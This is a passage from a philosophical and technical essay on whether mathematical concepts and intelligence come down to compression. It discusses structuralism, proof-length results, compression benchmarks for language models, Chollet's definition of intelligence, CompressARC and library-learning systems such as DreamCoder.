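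McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, goes further and argues that every pattern is real. Any set of data is the sum of any pattern we like and whatever is left over. Oceanographers, for instance, find several patterns in the same measurements of sea level. The earth's rotation makes the oceans bulge at the equator, and uneven gravity makes the sea about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka.

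McAllister objects to picking out the real patterns by how much they shorten the data, because the amount of shortening depends on the noise. If the cause of a pattern stays the same but everything else that affects the data changes, a different pattern may shorten the data most.

That objection doesn't carry over to mathematics, because a proof has no noise. A structure either satisfies the group axioms or it doesn't. The choice of language is a bigger problem for Dennett's test, as it was for Kolmogorov complexity. For any finite string, some universal machine has a one-bit program that outputs it, so the test works only if somebody fixes a reasonable language first.

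Mathematics also has rival patterns. Leibniz did calculus with infinitely small quantities. To find the slope of x², he could take an infinitesimal d, calculate ((x + d)² − x²)/d = 2x + d, and drop the d to get 2x. In the nineteenth century, Karl Weierstrass and others replaced infinitesimals with limits. In the 1960s, Abraham Robinson showed how to make infinitesimals rigorous. Both methods are correct, and they shorten much the same body of calculations.

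### Patterns with and without objects

Structuralism is the view that mathematics studies patterns. It draws on a puzzle that Paul Benacerraf raised in 1965. Set theorists can define the number 2 as {{∅}} or as {∅, {∅}}, where ∅ is the empty set, and arithmetic works equally well either way. Michael Resnik concludes in *Mathematics as a Science of Patterns* (1997) that a number is a position in a pattern and has no features except its relations to other positions. Stewart Shapiro adds in *Philosophy of Mathematics: Structure and Ontology* (1997) that these structures exist whether or not anything in the world has them, and that every coherent theory describes at least one.

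On this view, groups existed before anyone defined them, but so did every pointless structure that a coherent theory could describe. Mark Balaguer's version of platonism accepts just as many structures. Sider quotes its central claim in *Hamkins on Set-theoretic Pluralism*, that "any mathematical object which possibly could exist actually does exist". If every possible structure exists, existence can't explain why mathematicians study groups and ignore almost all the others. Structuralists still need something like compression, usefulness or taste to explain that.

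Hartry Field denies in *Science Without Numbers* (1980) that numbers exist. As a fictionalist, he thinks "7 is prime" is true only in the way that a statement about a character in a novel is true. He explains that mathematics is useful because it shortens reasoning. For example, if there are exactly 21 aardvarks, each has exactly three bugs on it, and each bug is on exactly one aardvark, then there are exactly 63 bugs. Pure logic can derive this without mentioning numbers, but just stating that there are at least 63 bugs takes 63 variables and 1,953 clauses to specify that no two are the same bug. Arithmetic needs only 21 × 3 = 63. Field argues that good mathematics never leads to a conclusion about the physical world that people could not have reached without it.

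Field therefore accepts the shortening but not the existence of mathematical objects. Constructivists, who hold that a mathematical statement is true only if there is a construction that proves it, can also accept most of the shortening. A finite search would settle whether a statement has a proof of at most 1,000 symbols in a given system, and constructivists generally agree that such questions have answers. Asvin G. treats mathematics as an experimental science of patterns in computation, in which truth means successfully predicting what a computation will produce. On this view too, nobody chooses the result of the computation. The dispute about whether mathematical objects exist therefore makes little difference to whether a statement has a short proof.

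### Evidence from history

Babylonian scribes used place notation in base 60 about 4,000 years ago. The Maya, who had no contact with them, also used place notation, but in base 20, though in their calendar the third place was worth 360 instead of 400. Both peoples independently found the same way to shorten numbers but used different bases, as the compromise would lead us to expect.

Most other cases are weaker. Newton and Leibniz had read many of the same mathematicians before they developed calculus, and János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky both started from Euclid when they developed non-Euclidean geometry. Chaitin's *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega* describes a stranger coincidence, in which the largely self-taught mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan and Douglas Lenat's program AM both came up with "maximally divisible numbers". One of these is 12, which has six divisors, more than any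 smaller number.

Chaitin uses this example to ask whether mathematics might have centred on such numbers instead of primes. The coincidence suggests that the concept is easy to find, but not that everyone who finds it will think it important. AM also depended partly on human mathematics, since Lenat gave it its first concepts and rules of thumb.

*Cauchy, infinitesimals and ghosts of departed quantifiers* (2017) uses the philosopher Ian Hacking's distinction between two models of how mathematics develops. On the "butterfly" model, its development is predetermined, like a caterpillar's into a butterfly. On the "Latin" model, it develops like a language, whose history could have gone differently. The paper objects to historians who assume that early calculus had to end in Weierstrass's limits. Robinson's later success with infinitesimals supports this objection, since it shows that they were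 not a dead end.

Barkeshli and colleagues take a middle position by comparing mathematics with evolution. Natural laws and selection strongly constrain living things, but many of their features depend on chance events. Vertebrates and octopuses, for example, evolved camera-like eyes separately, but the nerve fibres lie in front of the light-sensitive cells in vertebrates and behind them in octopuses. Place notation seems to be a similar case, with different traditions using different bases. The comparison with evolution is plausible but hard to check from history alone, because historians have only a few separate mathematical traditions to study, while biologists can compare many lineages that have been separate for hundreds of millions of years.

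### When the formal system changes

In logic, no computable function bounds how much changing the axioms can change the length of proofs, even for theorems that were already provable. By comparison, changing the base in which numbers are written changes their length by at most a constant factor.

Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski gave a short proof of this in 1971. Let T be a consistent system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and let A be a statement that T cannot prove. If we add A as an axiom, then "A or B" follows almost immediately for any statement B.

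Suppose there were a computable limit on how much longer T's proofs had to be without the new axiom A. A program could then decide whether T proves "A or B" by checking all of T's proofs up to that limit. But T proves "A or B" exactly when B follows from T together with "not A", and no program can decide that for every B. So no such limit exists, and some theorems of T have very short proofs with A but extremely long ones without it.

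Aksenov and colleagues add that the same thing can happen between two formulations of a theory that prove the same theorems. This is a serious problem for the view that the compressible parts of mathematics are the same whatever system people use.

It is less clear how much this matters for the theorems people value. The proof above relies on artificial statements of the form "A or B". Barkeshli and colleagues mention a much milder case, the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians pick one member from each of infinitely many sets at once. Any statement of Peano arithmetic that set theory proves with this axiom also has a proof without it, and an algorithm can convert the proof in polynomial time. They leave open whether most strong systems are roughly alike in this way. Comparing proofs of the same theorems in libraries with different foundations would help settle this.

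### Questions that the axioms do not settle

People can also disagree about which axioms to add, but some additions are much harder to reject than others. Goodstein's theorem is an example. It concerns sequences that start from a number written as a sum of powers of two, with the exponents written in the same way. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1, the next replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, this gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, the sequence also reaches 0, but the number of steps has more than 121 million digits.

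Goodstein's theorem says that every Goodstein sequence eventually reaches 0, whatever number it starts from. The theorem can be proved in set theory, but Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that it can't be proved in Peano arithmetic. Someone could therefore deny it without contradicting the Peano axioms. But hardly anyone thinks denying it is as good a choice as accepting it, because the theorem is about what happens in ordinary calculations.

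The continuum hypothesis is more controversial. Barkeshli and colleagues note that Gödel and the set theorist Hugh Woodin both hoped to find the "right" axioms for such questions. Hamkins (2012) argues in *Is the dream solution of the continuum hypothesis attainable?* that mathematicians will never settle the hypothesis by discovering a new axiom that they all regard as true. They have already worked in detail with universes of sets where it holds and others where it fails, so they would doubt any axiom that ruled out either kind.

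*How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom* (Hamkins, 2024) describes an imagined history in which mathematicians made infinitesimals rigorous early on and regarded them as part of the ordinary number system. They would have wanted to know that there was only one such system. The usual constructions all produce the same system if the continuum hypothesis is true, but can produce different ones if it is false. Mathematicians might therefore have accepted the hypothesis as an axiom needed even for calculus.

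This is good evidence that the choice of axioms can depend on the order of discoveries. But the effect is limited. Adding the hypothesis or its negation to the standard axioms doesn't make any new statement about the whole numbers provable, so a different order of discoveries could have changed the theory of infinite sets without changing the theorems of arithmetic.

### Running the history again

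Barkeshli and colleagues imagine two groups of mathematicians who cannot communicate but can each consult an oracle with access to everything provable. They ask whether the groups' mathematics would stay similar or diverge for ever. An unlimited oracle would be a poor test of definitions, though, because people who can ask for any answer have much less need for lemmas. For a better test, the groups would need limited time and memory.

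Computers could make a version of this experiment practical. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes having communities of AI systems develop mathematics along histories that never happened. One of its questions is when it would become natural to organise mathematics without treating the direction from inputs to outputs as special.

To test whether people find or make the compressible parts, researchers should start such programs without human libraries or textbooks. A language model trained on human writing would be unsuitable because its training data already includes the definition of a group. Each program should also start with a different language and different problems. Researchers could count two definitions as the same if they cover the same structures and each has a short translation into the other.

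If most of the programs arrived at the concept of a group, that would be strong evidence that the concept exists before anyone defines it. If only programs with similar languages and problems arrived at it, the concept would depend more on people's choices. The programs might also shorten the same theorems equally well using concepts that have no short translations into one another, in which case the lesson of the number bases would apply to mathematics in general.

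A program might also fail to define groups because it doesn't need them. Asvin G. points out that people have little working memory, so they use many concepts and do little calculation with each. A machine might use few concepts and do a vast amount of calculation. The experiment would therefore also have to vary the programs' memory and computing time, to separate what the mathematics allows from what is convenient for a particular program.

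## Whether better compressors are more capable

Machines that developed their own mathematics might choose different concepts, depending on their memory and computing time. If the intelligence claim is right, the machines that compress better should still be more capable, and the same should hold for people. The identity reading is false if a system's ability changes while its compression stays the same. The sufficiency reading is false if a system compresses better without becoming more capable, and the necessity reading is false if a system is capable without compressing.

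### Text models

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang and colleagues compressed data using arithmetic coding with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained mainly on text. This method reduced small patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recordings of speech to 16.4%. PNG, which was designed for images, reduced the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, which was designed for sound, reduced the recordings to 30.3%.

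These figures leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while each dataset was only one gigabyte, so sending the model too would make the message over 140 times as long as the original data. Delétang and colleagues also trained much smaller networks on Wikipedia text. These compressed text better than standard compressors even with their parameters counted, but they made image and audio data larger.

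Chinchilla's results give the sufficiency reading some support, since a system trained to compress one kind of data also compressed other kinds well. But a model can save many bits on a photograph without understanding what it shows, because neighbouring points usually have similar brightness.

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang and colleagues measured how many bits per character about 30 public language models needed to compress recent web pages, computer code and mathematical papers. They then compared these figures with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematical reasoning. In each area, average scores rose almost linearly as bits per character fell, with a correlation of about −0.95.

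This result is the best evidence that compression and ability go together, and no model in the sample did well on the benchmarks while compressing badly. It doesn't show that compression produces ability, because larger models with more training data do better at both, so size and data could explain much of the relationship. Separating the causes would require models of the same size, trained on the same data, that differ in how well they compress.

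The models in the sample had also been trained only to predict text. Developers usually then train a model to follow instructions, which often makes it slightly worse at predicting ordinary text but far more useful. Many recent models also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and they tend to solve harder problems when given more time to reason. The extra time changes neither their parameters nor the number of bits they need to encode a given text. If "compression" means the code length a model assigns to text, these cases refute the identity reading.

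### Counting bits for a whole system

A defender can reply that we should measure the whole system, including its tools and computing time. Qin and Zhang (2026) propose a way to do this in *Agentic System as Compressor*. A sender and receiver share a model, tools and a task description. The sender transmits only what the receiver still needs to produce the desired result.

If the receiver has to reproduce one exact text, the sender uses arithmetic coding. If many results are acceptable, the sender and receiver can both run the system with the same list of random seeds, which are numbers that fix its random choices. The sender looks for a seed that produces an acceptable result and transmits its position in the list, which takes five bits for a list of 32 seeds. If no seed works, the sender uses arithmetic coding instead. One more bit indicates which method the sender used.

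In each of the following experiments, the added component shortened the code.

| Material to encode | Added component | Bits without it | Bits with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text written backwards | a program that reverses each line | 2.877 per byte | 0.742 per byte |
| Chess moves | a list of the legal moves | 9.828 per move | 6.545 per move |
| Hidden parts of proteins | a related protein as a template | 200.65 per protein | 116.80 per protein |
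| Answers to questions | relevant documents | 24.46 per answer | 6.17 per answer |

This measure has the advantage of showing progress on tasks where a system almost never succeeds. A component that raises the chance of success from 2^−100 to 2^−10 saves 90 bits, though both success rates look like zero.

The measure also depends on computing time. In an experiment with children's stories, the sender transmitted a short summary from which the receiver's model could write a story with the same characters, events and ending. The average code length fell from 292.1 bits when the sender tried one summary to 175.3 when it tried eight and 127.5 when it tried 64, so most of the gain came early.

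However, the shared tools and documents don't count toward the code length, so putting every answer in the documents would reduce it almost to zero. The chess result has a different problem, because its code length depends on how well the system predicts the moves people made in 100 games from an online chess site. A system that predicted weak players' moves perfectly would need no bits to encode them, but it would play as weakly as they did if it chose its own moves the same way.

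In the story experiment, eight tries were enough to find a working summary for every story, so a success rate would not show the later reductions in code length. Code length adds less information in another experiment, where a program had to generate proteins that a checker would accept as members of a given family. When the program could use the checker's feedback to repair its attempts, its success rate rose from 68% to 98%, and the average code length fell from 402.99 to 27.58 bits. But a success takes only about six bits under this scheme, so each failure must take more than 1,000, and the average shows little more than how often the program failed. Qin and Zhang build their measure on the identity reading, the view that compression is intelligence, so their results can't also test it.

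### Learning efficiently

François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence differently. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines it as efficiency in acquiring skills. A chess program may have great skill, but on this view the intelligence belongs to whoever or whatever produced the program. For each task, a learner's score depends on

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

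Chollet's measure weights each task by its value and averages over a chosen range of tasks. He thinks intelligence only makes sense relative to some set of problems, and he recommends using the problems people face. Legg and Hutter's measure instead covers all computable environments.

Three of the terms use Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose that the shortest program with enough skill at a task is 1,000 bits long.

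- Priors are the part of that program that the learner already has at the start. If its initial state would save 300 of the 1,000 bits, its priors are 0.3.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the learner receives at each step of training, added up. If it takes in the other 700 bits the first time it sees them, its experience is 0.7.
- Generalisation difficulty is the part of the program that would still be missing if one had the learner's initial state and the shortest program that did perfectly in training. If 400 bits would still be missing, the difficulty is 0.4.

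Leaving aside skill and value, this learner scores 0.4/(0.3 + 0.7), or 0.4. A slower learner that had to see all the information twice would have an experience of 1.4 and score about 0.24, even if it ended up with the same program.

Chollet argues that preparing for an uncertain future conflicts with compressing the behaviour that worked in the past. In his example, a learner sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). One of the shortest rules that fit them is "x is greater than 0", but this rule mislabels a third point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stored both earlier points and copied the label of the nearest one would get it right. Chollet also thinks that a ten-year-old who had learned only the simplest way to get as much candy as possible would be badly prepared for later life. Children play games and learn things that are useless now but may help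 later.

The example with points depends on the label of the third point, −0.1. If it had been labelled false, the short rule would have been right and the nearest neighbour wrong. More importantly, Chollet's objection is to compressing behaviour, while the claim about intelligence is usually about compressing experience. A lossless description of a child's first ten years would include everything the child saw, even what seemed useless. Solomonoff's predictor also keeps every program that fits the data so far, not only the shortest.

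So Chollet gives a good reason not to identify intelligence with finding the shortest rule that has worked so far. His definition also conflicts with the identity reading if we compare only final models, because a fast learner and a slow learner can end up with the same model. The conflict is smaller if we count the bits used throughout training, as prequential coding does, because the slow learner then needs a longer message.

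Chollet doesn't present his definition as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that learning skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word.

### Solving a puzzle by compressing it

Chollet designed a set of visual puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure this kind of efficiency. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules use simple ideas that people learn early, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

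*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* describes CompressARC, a program by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu that tries to solve these puzzles by compression alone. It learns from nothing except the puzzle in front of it. The ideal would be to find the shortest program that prints the whole puzzle, with any grid at all in place of the missing answer. A rule that shortens the description of the known grids should then fill in the missing one sensibly. Since nobody can search all programs, CompressARC uses a neural network:

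1. It starts with a small network with random weights and feeds it random numbers.
2. The network turns these numbers into a probability for each colour in each cell of every grid, including the missing one.
3. CompressARC adds up two code lengths. One is the information in the input numbers, which grows as they move away from pure noise. The other is the number of bits needed to encode the known cells using the network's probabilities. The missing grid adds nothing, because any answer is allowed.
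4. It adjusts the inputs and weights to reduce the total, and repeats this 2,000 times. This takes about 20 minutes per puzzle.
5. It uses the network's predictions for the missing grid as its answer.

In one puzzle, light blue lines divide each grid into boxes, and the solver has to colour each box according to its direction from the centre. After 50 steps, CompressARC had copied the blue lines into its answer. After 200 steps, it was filling the spaces between them with blobs of colour, and after 350 it had matched most colours to the right directions. By the end, only four of the 18 parts of its input still held any information. They recorded where the lines were and which colour went with which direction, which is roughly how a person would state the rule. But in some repeat runs, one of these four parts also lost its information, and the program then usually failed to find the answer.

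CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles, with two guesses at each. A standard image network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved 0.75% of the evaluation set. CompressARC's scores are low by current standards, on a benchmark that Chollet, quoted by Simon Willison, described as "the simplest, most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible". OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on a different set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2024, and other models passed 90% the following year. Unlike CompressARC, those models had learned from vast amounts of other data.

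It is less clear that compression explains the result. The total in step 3 leaves out the network's 76,000 weights, on the grounds that the space they take up hardly varies. A typical puzzle has about eight known grids of 90 cells, and listing them in ten colours takes only about 2,400 bits. Even at one bit each, the weights would take up over 30 times as much space. In prequential coding, Bob recreates the weights by repeating the training, but the receiver couldn't do that here because the training uses the puzzle. So CompressARC compresses only the part of the description that it counts, and the complete description is much longer than the data.

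Liao and Gu also built much knowledge into the network, which they call "heavily engineered". For instance, it treats all colours alike and treats a rotated or reflected puzzle like the original. They used the training puzzles to help choose these features, although the network never trains on them. The ordinary image network differed in both its design and what it minimised, so the comparison can't separate the effect of compression from that of design.

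CompressARC therefore supports the view that shortening a description is enough to produce some ability to solve new problems, if the right assumptions are already in place. It offers little support for the view that compression is necessary. An untrained search through possible rules solved 40% of another set of the puzzles, though such a search may also favour short rules.

### The weakest rule instead of the shortest

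In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2023) argues that learners should choose the weakest rule that fits the data, meaning the one that allows the most possible outcomes, and should not prefer short rules at all. (This is not the Bennett who proposed logical depth.) A short rule can be very restrictive. For example, "All things are blue crabs" rules out nearly everything.

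One of Bennett's examples has six possible outcomes, each a list of features written as letters. Two of them are the right answers to a known task. The rule "contains z" allows only those two. The rule "contains j and k" is longer and also gives the right answers to the task. It is weaker because it allows two more outcomes, which can arise only in other situations.

Bennett offers a proof that the weaker rule is more likely to work on a larger task that includes the known one. Three of the six outcomes can't arise in the known task, so there are eight (2³) possible sets of further right answers. The proof assumes that all larger tasks are equally likely and counts the sets that lie entirely within what a rule allows. "Contains z" allows none of the three outcomes, so it covers only one of the eight sets, the empty one. "Contains j and k" allows two outcomes, so it covers four sets.

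This count doesn't penalise a rule for allowing wrong answers, but by Bennett's own definition a rule succeeds only if it allows all the right answers to a task and no wrong ones. By that standard each rule matches exactly one of the eight sets, so the rules are equally likely to succeed. So are any two rules that fit the known task, because each makes exactly one prediction about any larger task. The proof therefore seems to establish less than Bennett claims.

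The experiments don't depend on the proof. Bennett used eight-bit strings, with the first four bits as the input to an addition or multiplication and the last four as the result. This gives 16 correct strings for each operation. Bennett gave the program some of them, and it built two logical rules that fit, the weakest and the shortest. It then tried to restore a missing bit in all 16 strings with each rule. The table shows how often it restored all 16 correctly.

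| Strings seen | Addition, weakest rule | Addition, shortest rule | Multiplication, weakest rule | Multiplication, shortest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

With six strings, the two rules for addition did equally well within the margin of error. With 14, the weakest rule succeeded almost three times as often as the other. Bennett concludes that compression is neither necessary nor sufficient for the best generalisation.

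Two small arithmetic problems can't establish that in general, but they do show that the shortest rule in a given language can be a poor choice, which counts against a simple form of the sufficiency reading. A defender of compression can answer that the language was badly chosen. Any preference among rules corresponds to some code, so a code that gave weak rules the shortest codewords would turn Bennett's advice into a form of MDL. But the same reply would work for any successful learning method, so the claim that good learners compress would then give almost no guidance on which rules they should choose.

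### Memory and categories in people

People remember some sequences much more easily than others of the same length. *A Theory of Memory for Binary Sequences* (Planton, Dehaene and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this depends on compression. It proposes that people store a sequence made from two sounds or two pictures as a short program, in an inner language with instructions for repeating, switching and nesting one pattern inside another. The 16-item sequence AABBAABBAABBAABB can be stored as a short program that produces two of one item, then two of the other, and does that four times. ABAAABBBBABBAABA, which is just as long, needs a longer program.

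In five experiments, people heard or saw a sequence several times and then had to notice when an item was wrong. The longer a sequence's shortest program, the more complex people judged it to be and the worse they were at detecting errors. Program length predicted this better than six other measures of complexity.

It also added a good deal to a simpler explanation, that people learn how often each item follows another. In the regular sequence above, A and B are each followed by A about as often as by B. Someone who tracked only these pairs could predict the sequence no better than the flips of a fair coin, even though its pattern is obvious.

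These experiments are good evidence that human memory uses something like compression by programs, as we would expect on the necessity reading. But they compare sequences, not people, so they don't show whether people who compress better are more intelligent. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) cites an earlier study that compared people by age and found that they were best at producing random-looking sequences at about 25. Producing such sequences requires noticing patterns and avoiding them. The result fits what psychologists know about how other mental abilities change with age, but it connects compression to intelligence only loosely.

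In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani and colleagues found that people and language models categorize words differently. They used 1,049 words in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from classic experiments in which people rated how typical each item was of its category. Most people think a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. They sorted the same words into groups by how the models represented them, then scored each set of groups on how much information was needed to specify it and how much the items within each group varied.

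The models' groups matched the human categories much better than chance, but they were more compressed by this measure and only weakly reflected typicality. Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour compression over the distinctions people keep because they are useful in context. If they are right, compressing more doesn't make a system's concepts more like ours. This is a problem for the sufficiency reading if human concepts are the standard.

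The comparison is probably biased towards the models, though. The method that sorted the words is designed to minimise the variation within each group, which is part of the score, and human categories weren't chosen that way. People also use categories to decide what to eat, buy or avoid. A description covering all those uses might be shorter with the human categories, just as a wider range of data favoured Kepler's laws over the stenographer's abbreviations.

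### Good predictions without the expected concepts

The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits is a clearer problem for the sufficiency reading. It predicted the planets' paths accurately and could therefore have encoded them in few bits, but it didn't learn a consistent law of force.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. They trained models on lists of moves and then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The models often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. A model that only has to predict legal moves gains nothing by distinguishing two boards that allow the same ones. The distinctions a compressor keeps therefore depend on what it has to predict, and another task may require different ones.

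The transformer was not the best possible compressor of the orbits. Newton's laws generated the data, so a program that used them would compress it even better. A defender can use this point to keep the claim about ideal compression, but only by giving up the claim that very good compression, by ordinary standards, is enough. The defence is the same as saying that a zip program doesn't compress a novel very well.

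Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues tried to measure compression in language models directly. They gave the models 100 short binary sequences and asked for a formula that would reproduce each one. A correct formula could earn up to one point, depending on how much it compressed the sequence. A correct answer that only listed the positions of the 1s could earn up to a tenth of a point, and a copy of the sequence up to a hundredth. The final score was the average.

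ChatGPT-4.5 scored highest of the language models, at 0.042, by listing positions every time. Several others copied every sequence and scored 0.007 or 0.008. Newer models, including ChatGPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, got every sequence wrong and scored 0. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that models can get worse at basic algorithmic reasoning while improving on benchmarks designed for people.

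If the score measures compression, this contradicts the linear relationship Huang and colleagues found. It would also count against the necessity reading, since more capable models would compress worse. Yet Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues argue that compression is necessary for scientific and mathematical comprehension.

The score probably measures something narrower. Many short sequences have no formula shorter than themselves in any ordinary language, so copying the sequence can be the best compression available, but copying earns almost no credit on the test. A model that tries to write a formula and fails scores lower than one that doesn't try. Models that can write working software can very likely copy a short string too, so their scores of 0 may reflect how they interpreted the request.

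Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues assign their own method a perfect score of 1 by design. It uses the outputs of a very large number of small programs to find ones that produce each piece of a sequence. That may make it an excellent compressor of short sequences, but it can't follow a conversation or plan a journey. The researchers accept that a system could excel at their test without common sense or the ability to pursue goals.

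## Whether a search for compression can produce new concepts

Finding a formula for a given string of digits is a different task from inventing a concept that makes many formulas shorter. According to the building objection, compression can account for finding the formula but not for inventing the concept. The objection would be much weaker if a system rewarded for brevity invented useful concepts that people had not given it.

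### Naming what programs share

Library learning is the most direct way to try this. It usually works in a cycle:

1. The system searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, using a small stock of basic operations.
2. It collects the programs that work and looks for parts they share. A shared part can have blanks that each program fills in differently.
3. For each candidate part, it adds up how long all the programs would be if the part had a name, and includes the length of the definition.
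4. It adds the best candidate to its stock, rewrites the programs and goes back to searching.

Suppose it has found the three programs in the table. Letters, operation signs, names and the equals sign of a definition each count as one symbol, and brackets don't count. One candidate is a name for squaring, sq(u) = u × u. Another is a name for the squared difference, D(u, v) = (u − v) × (u − v).

| | No new name | With sq | With D |
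|---|---|---|---|
| (a − b) × (a − b) + (c − d) × (c − d) | 15 | 9 | 7 |
| (a − b) × (a − b) | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| m × (a − b) × (a − b) | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Definition | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| Total | 31 | 25 | 26 |

Squaring gives the shortest total, by one symbol. D shortens the programs more, but its definition is longer. If the system later solves two more tasks that each need one squared difference, the totals become 33 with sq and 32 with D, so the rule selects D instead. The concept selected therefore depends on which problems the system has solved.

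So far this only shortens programs that already exist, but it also makes the next search faster. Suppose the next task is to find a program for the squared distance between two points in space, which is the sum of three squared differences. Written out in full, the program takes 23 symbols. With a stock of ten symbols (six coordinates, m and the three operation signs), there are 10²³ sequences of that length, and trying a million a second would take about three billion years. With D as an eleventh symbol, the program is only 11 symbols long. There are about 2.9 × 10¹¹ sequences of that length, and trying them all at the same rate would take a little over three days.

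D adds nothing to what the language can express, so Fodor could say that the system has learned nothing new. But a limited searcher could not have reached the program for distance without D, which answers the part of the building objection about search time. This answer depends on the new tasks resembling the old ones. If the next task did not involve differences, D would only slow the search.

### DreamCoder, Stitch and Lilo

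Kevin Ellis and colleagues published the best-known system of this kind, DreamCoder, in 2021. It alternates between waking and sleeping phases. While waking, it searches for programs, guided by a neural network that predicts which operations a task needs. While sleeping, it adds names to its library and trains the network on the programs it has found and on random programs built from the library (its "dreams"). It scores each new name with a version of the MDL sum, with the library as the model and the programs as the data.

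In one experiment with tasks on lists of numbers, DreamCoder defined an operation that keeps the items that pass a test, another that finds the largest item, and a third that finds the nth largest. It then wrote a program that sorts a list by finding the largest item, the second largest and so on. Written using only the operations DreamCoder started with, that program has 32 function calls. Ellis and colleagues estimated that brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it.

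In another experiment, DreamCoder started with little more than the operations of the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp, and 20 simple tasks. It rediscovered two procedures that programmers now regard as basic: "fold", which works through a list and combines its items, and "unfold", which builds a list up. It then used them to define more familiar operations. DreamCoder also worked on 60 laws and identities from physics and mathematics, starting from arithmetic and some operations on lists. It defined the main operations of vector algebra, and then a template for inverse-square laws that covers both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law for electric charges.

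All of this was new to DreamCoder, but people already knew it. Barkeshli and colleagues, who list DreamCoder among the systems that inspired them, accept that a system can be a discoverer even if people already know what it finds. They require only that it go beyond its own starting knowledge, using a language that would also let it go beyond human knowledge.

To see how much the compression score contributed, Ellis and colleagues compared DreamCoder with a version that learned no library and another that stored whole solutions instead of the parts they shared. The full system generally solved more new tasks than either, which is fairly good evidence that storing shared parts helps beyond the effect of a larger memory.

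But the designers contributed a great deal. They chose tasks with parts in common, without which a compressor would find nothing to name. The data in the physics experiment was already divided into quantities such as mass, charge and distance, so DreamCoder could find the pattern in Newton's law without having to invent mass. It probably couldn't have invented mass anyway, because every name in its library expands into older names, and "mass" does not.

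Stitch, which Matthew Bowers and colleagues published in 2023, does only the compression. It takes a collection of finished programs and looks for the part that would shorten them most if it were given a name and reused. It starts from an almost entirely blank pattern and fills in the blanks one at a time. Filling in a blank never adds places where the pattern fits. So if a partly filled pattern fits two places that take up 14 symbols between them, completing it can't save more than 14, and Stitch drops it once it has found a pattern that saves more. This made Stitch thousands of times faster than the corresponding part of DreamCoder. The building objection applies to Stitch, since somebody else has to supply the programs.

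In Lilo, Gabriel Grand and colleagues had a language model write programs and used Stitch to compress them. A language model then gave each new part a readable name and a description, which they found helped the system use the parts in later programs. A compression score is the same whether a part is named "f17" or "squared difference". If readable names help, the system is drawing on what the language model learned from people, and compression alone doesn't explain its success.

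### Scores for theorems and concepts

Library learning shortens solutions to tasks that people have set. An artificial mathematician would also have to decide what to work on. Bengio and Whitammer (2024), in *Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts Towards an AI Mathematician*, propose compression as the objective for that choice too. They hypothesize that a new theorem is useful to the extent that adding it to the known theorems gives a better summary of everything provable. A good summary is short, and many provable statements follow from it in a small number of steps.

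A small example shows how the score works. Suppose the library contains the fact that 0 has a property P and the rule that whenever x has P, so does x + 1. Each use of a rule is one step, and k is 10. The library then reaches ten statements, that 1 to 10 have P. Adding the fact that 100 has P brings in 100 to 110, for a total of 21. Adding instead the rule that whenever x has P, so does x + 100, brings the total to 65, because each combination of up to ten steps of 1 and 100 leads to a different number. This rule and the fact about 100 are of similar length, so the rule scores higher. Joining them with "and" into a single theorem would gain nothing, because its length would be about the sum of theirs.

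This improves on a score that looks only at the length of a theorem's own proof. A statement that a system has no short proof of 0 = 1 would score badly, because little follows from it. This measure also rewards a theorem for later use, as Branwen thinks mathematicians do. But the target is every provable statement, including endless combinations that nobody wants, and a library that summarised those well could be useless to people. Someone has to specify which statements matter and how much. Bengio and Whitammer suggest testing a related ability, guessing whether an unseen statement is provable, on part of Mathlib or on problems chosen for teaching. That would make the test manageable, but the choice of test would bring human taste back in.

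Their proposal is also mainly about which theorems to keep. They mention that an agent might define new symbols and methods of proof, and speculate that a small working memory, like ours, might push it towards abstractions. An agent would form concepts mostly by making these definitions and abstractions.

Older programs used other scores. In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti generated conjectures in the form of inequalities about graphs (networks of points and links). It kept a new inequality only if the bound was tighter than every earlier one for at least one known graph. This rule removes redundant conjectures, which is a modest form of compression, but it doesn't reward a conjecture for shortening anything.

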